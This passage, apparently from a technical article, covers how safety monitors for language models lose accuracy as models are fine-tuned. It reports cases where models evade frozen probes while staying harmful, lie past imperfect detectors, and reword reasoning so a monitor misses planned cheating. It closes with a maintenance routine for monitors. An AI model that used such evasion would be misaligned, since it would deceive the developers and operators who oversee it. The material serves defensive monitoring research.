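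The sources of the requests may also explain why the old thresholds held up much better than in Shire and Kim's tests. Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which the probes separated almost perfectly, so scores could drift somewhat without crossing a threshold set in the gap. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies among the highest harmless scores, so even a small shift in scores pushes many prompts across it. In the models whose refusals had weakened, the old probes applied at the end of the request kept a median of 84% of their separation on requests from new sources.

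### Monitors calibrated on LoRA and applied to full fine-tuning

A developer can also monitor the model itself during training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They looked for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, misbehaves in unrelated conversations.

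Before training, they found directions in the model's activations for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. During training, they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations, and computed the drift along each trait's direction d:

drift = (current average − average before training)·d

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then used the seven drifts to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers. The monitor flagged any saved version of the model whose estimate exceeded 6%.

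Nghiem and colleagues calibrated monitors on LoRA training. On new datasets, these monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The researchers then applied the monitors, with the same threshold, to models trained with full fine-tuning. The monitors missed about 21.5% of the dangerous versions and flagged at most 2.6% of the safe ones, and AUROC fell from 0.989 to between 0.92 and 0.93. Drift built up over roughly 60 steps with LoRA but leveled off within 10 with full fine-tuning, so the same amount of drift no longer corresponded to the same amount of misbehavior.

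Other changes to the monitored model reduced detection more. Monitors calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibrating on that model's own training runs cut the share missed to 16.4%. Recalibration did not solve the detection problem when the model was misaligned before training began. The method measures change since the start of training, so it needs a starting model that the developer has good reason to trust.

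### Training a model against a probe

None of the experiments so far trained the model to change the monitor's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this to test whether training against a probe could improve a model's behavior, and whether anyone could still monitor the model afterward.

For harmfulness, they used two models that readily help with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and the other was Mistral 7B, which had no such safeguards. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. At each step the model wrote answers, one or more probes scored every token, and the researchers updated LoRA weights to reduce

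loss = (1/n) Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t)) + β × KL

n is the number of tokens in the answers, and z_k(h_t) is the score of probe k at token t. A positive score marks the token as harmful or dishonest. With a single probe, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. The KL term keeps the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original model's, and β sets the term's weight.

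In one version, the researchers kept the probes frozen. In another, they updated the probes after every change to the model by running the original labeled texts through the changed model and continuing to train the probes on the new activations. They also compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 nonlinear ones.

The first two result columns show how harmful the answers to 40 new requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two give the AUROC of a fresh linear probe that the researchers trained on the finished model.

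| Probes used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Fresh probe, Mistral | Fresh probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 16 nonlinear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Both models evaded the frozen probes, with the probe loss falling to zero while the answers stayed harmful. Training had moved the activations for harmful and harmless answers in the same direction, until both were on the harmless side of the threshold. The two groups were still separate, so a fresh probe could tell them apart. Updated probes followed the shift, turning by as much as 90 degrees during training, and the models could no longer evade them by shifting all the activations together.

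The models became less harmful without learning to refuse. With updated probes, at most 1% of their answers were open refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. Few operators would want to deploy a model that gives such answers, even though they are harmless.

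The honesty results are cleaner. On 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, training with one updated linear probe raised the share of honest answers from 47% to 63%. The share reached 70% with 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with 16 linear ones. The answers stayed coherent, and the model often challenged false premises. The researchers chose the most honest saved version using the same prompts, which inflates the gains somewhat. New probes fitted after training to detect dishonesty scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

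The models mostly kept their utility. The researchers averaged scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and considered only versions that kept at least 95% of the original average. Individual scores could still fall within that limit. On Llama with 16 updated probes, instruction following dropped from 0.58 to 0.51 while arithmetic rose from 0.50 to 0.56, though each of these tests had only 100 questions.

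An ordinary update could also undo the safety gained from probe training. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original Llama, with its normal safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12.

### The dispute over using monitors in training

Many safety researchers consider this kind of training a mistake. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the best-known statements of the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". If the training teaches the model only to hide its misbehavior, the monitor will no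 longer detect it.

The frozen probes in the September study failed in this way. The results with updated probes are evidence against a blanket ban, and they are somewhat surprising. A model can evade one fixed probe and leave the property visible to the next, but evading a probe that keeps adapting might require hiding the property altogether, which did not happen in this study.

This evidence comes from training runs of only 30 to 50 steps, on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and longer training might produce ways of hiding that these runs did not. The main test of fresh probes used labeled texts from existing datasets, so it shows that the trained model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text, not that a probe would catch the model's own misbehavior. In one harmless recipe, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", which suggests that it partly detects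 the topic. The researchers also report AUROC rather than recall at a low false positive rate, and Shire and Kim's results show how much AUROC can hide.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that training on one monitor can be a reasonable tradeoff if other reliable methods remain, and that the main problem arises when a developer has trained on all of them.

### What decides between honesty and evasion

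The outcome depends on details that developers can control. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a less direct use of a monitor. A lie detector helped to label pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive, and models then learned from the labels. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a detected lie, so lying was rewarded more than honesty only when the detector missed it.

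Recall, the share of lies the detector catches, made the largest difference. In GRPO, the model writes many answers and learns which ones earn the highest reward. Models trained this way with a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. With sufficiently high recall, they became honest. The model finds undetected lies by trial and error, and a detector with higher recall leaves fewer to find.

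The training method also mattered. DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model doesn't explore new answers during training. At realistic levels of recall, DPO kept the deception rate below 25%.

The KL penalty also mattered. When the detector caught around 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to about 90% undetected lies. When the detector caught 90% of lies, the penalty had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers increasingly train reasoning models with very weak KL penalties, so penalties strong enough to help may be impractical for the largest models.

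Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) used probe scores as part of a model's reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* summarizes their results and Cundy and Gleave's as showing that training on a probe can lead to evasion, depending on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and regularization penalties such as the KL term.

Many of the evasive models' lies scored below the threshold used in training but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms. An operator who knows which threshold the developer trained against should look closely at answers that score just below it.

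Another risk is that the model deliberately conceals its misbehavior. Shire and Kim review earlier work which found that models trained to do this can lower a probe's score while the behavior remains.

### What a separate text monitor gains and loses

Updating the monitored model barely affects a text monitor that reads user requests, because users write that text. If the monitor reads the model's answers, its weights remain valid but its threshold may not, since the new model can be wordier or more cautious. The operator can also use the same text monitor to compare two versions of a model on one scale, which is hard with probes that need refitting.

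A monitor that reads the original model's activations can't be fooled by shifts in the trained model's activations, but it can still be fooled by changes in wording. Cundy and Gleave evaluated their lie detector this way, so it worked like a separate network reading the text, and the trained models got past it by changing what they wrote. With a very weak KL penalty, one model began every answer with the same odd formula about responding with caution and initial reports. Cundy and Gleave also describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalized a model whenever a text monitor found a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. The model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

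To detect lies that read exactly like honest answers, the operator still needs access to the model's activations and has to do the maintenance that this requires.

### A maintenance routine

1. Store a set of harmless prompts from ordinary traffic and a set of labeled harmful cases, with the monitor's scores for both. Run them through every new version of the model before release, in the format that the service uses.

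2. Check the false positive rate first, and set the threshold again if it has moved. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a true rate of 1%, chance alone puts the measured rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

3. Measure recall at the new threshold on fresh labeled cases, including some of the new model's own answers. The stored cases can't show whether the new model misbehaves in new ways.

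4. Refit the probe on the new model's activations and compare it with the old one on cases that neither has used. If the refitted probe catches clearly more at the same false positive rate, replace the old one. For a branch, retrain its layers on the new model's activations. If refitting doesn't help, try another token or layer before concluding that the information is gone.

5. Keep at least one monitor out of training entirely. Its scores shouldn't serve as a reward, help to label training data or decide which saved version of the model to release, because each of these uses favors models that score well on it. A second probe trained on the same examples is a poor choice, since Aremu and colleagues found that new probes settle on nearly the same direction. If the developer trains on a probe, a text monitor is the better one to hold back, supplemented for lies that the text doesn't reveal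 by a probe trained on different data.

6. After any training that used a monitor's score, have people review a sample of conversations that this monitor passed and the held-back monitor flagged. A growing number of real misbehavior cases in that sample is a sign that the model has learned to evade the monitor used in training.
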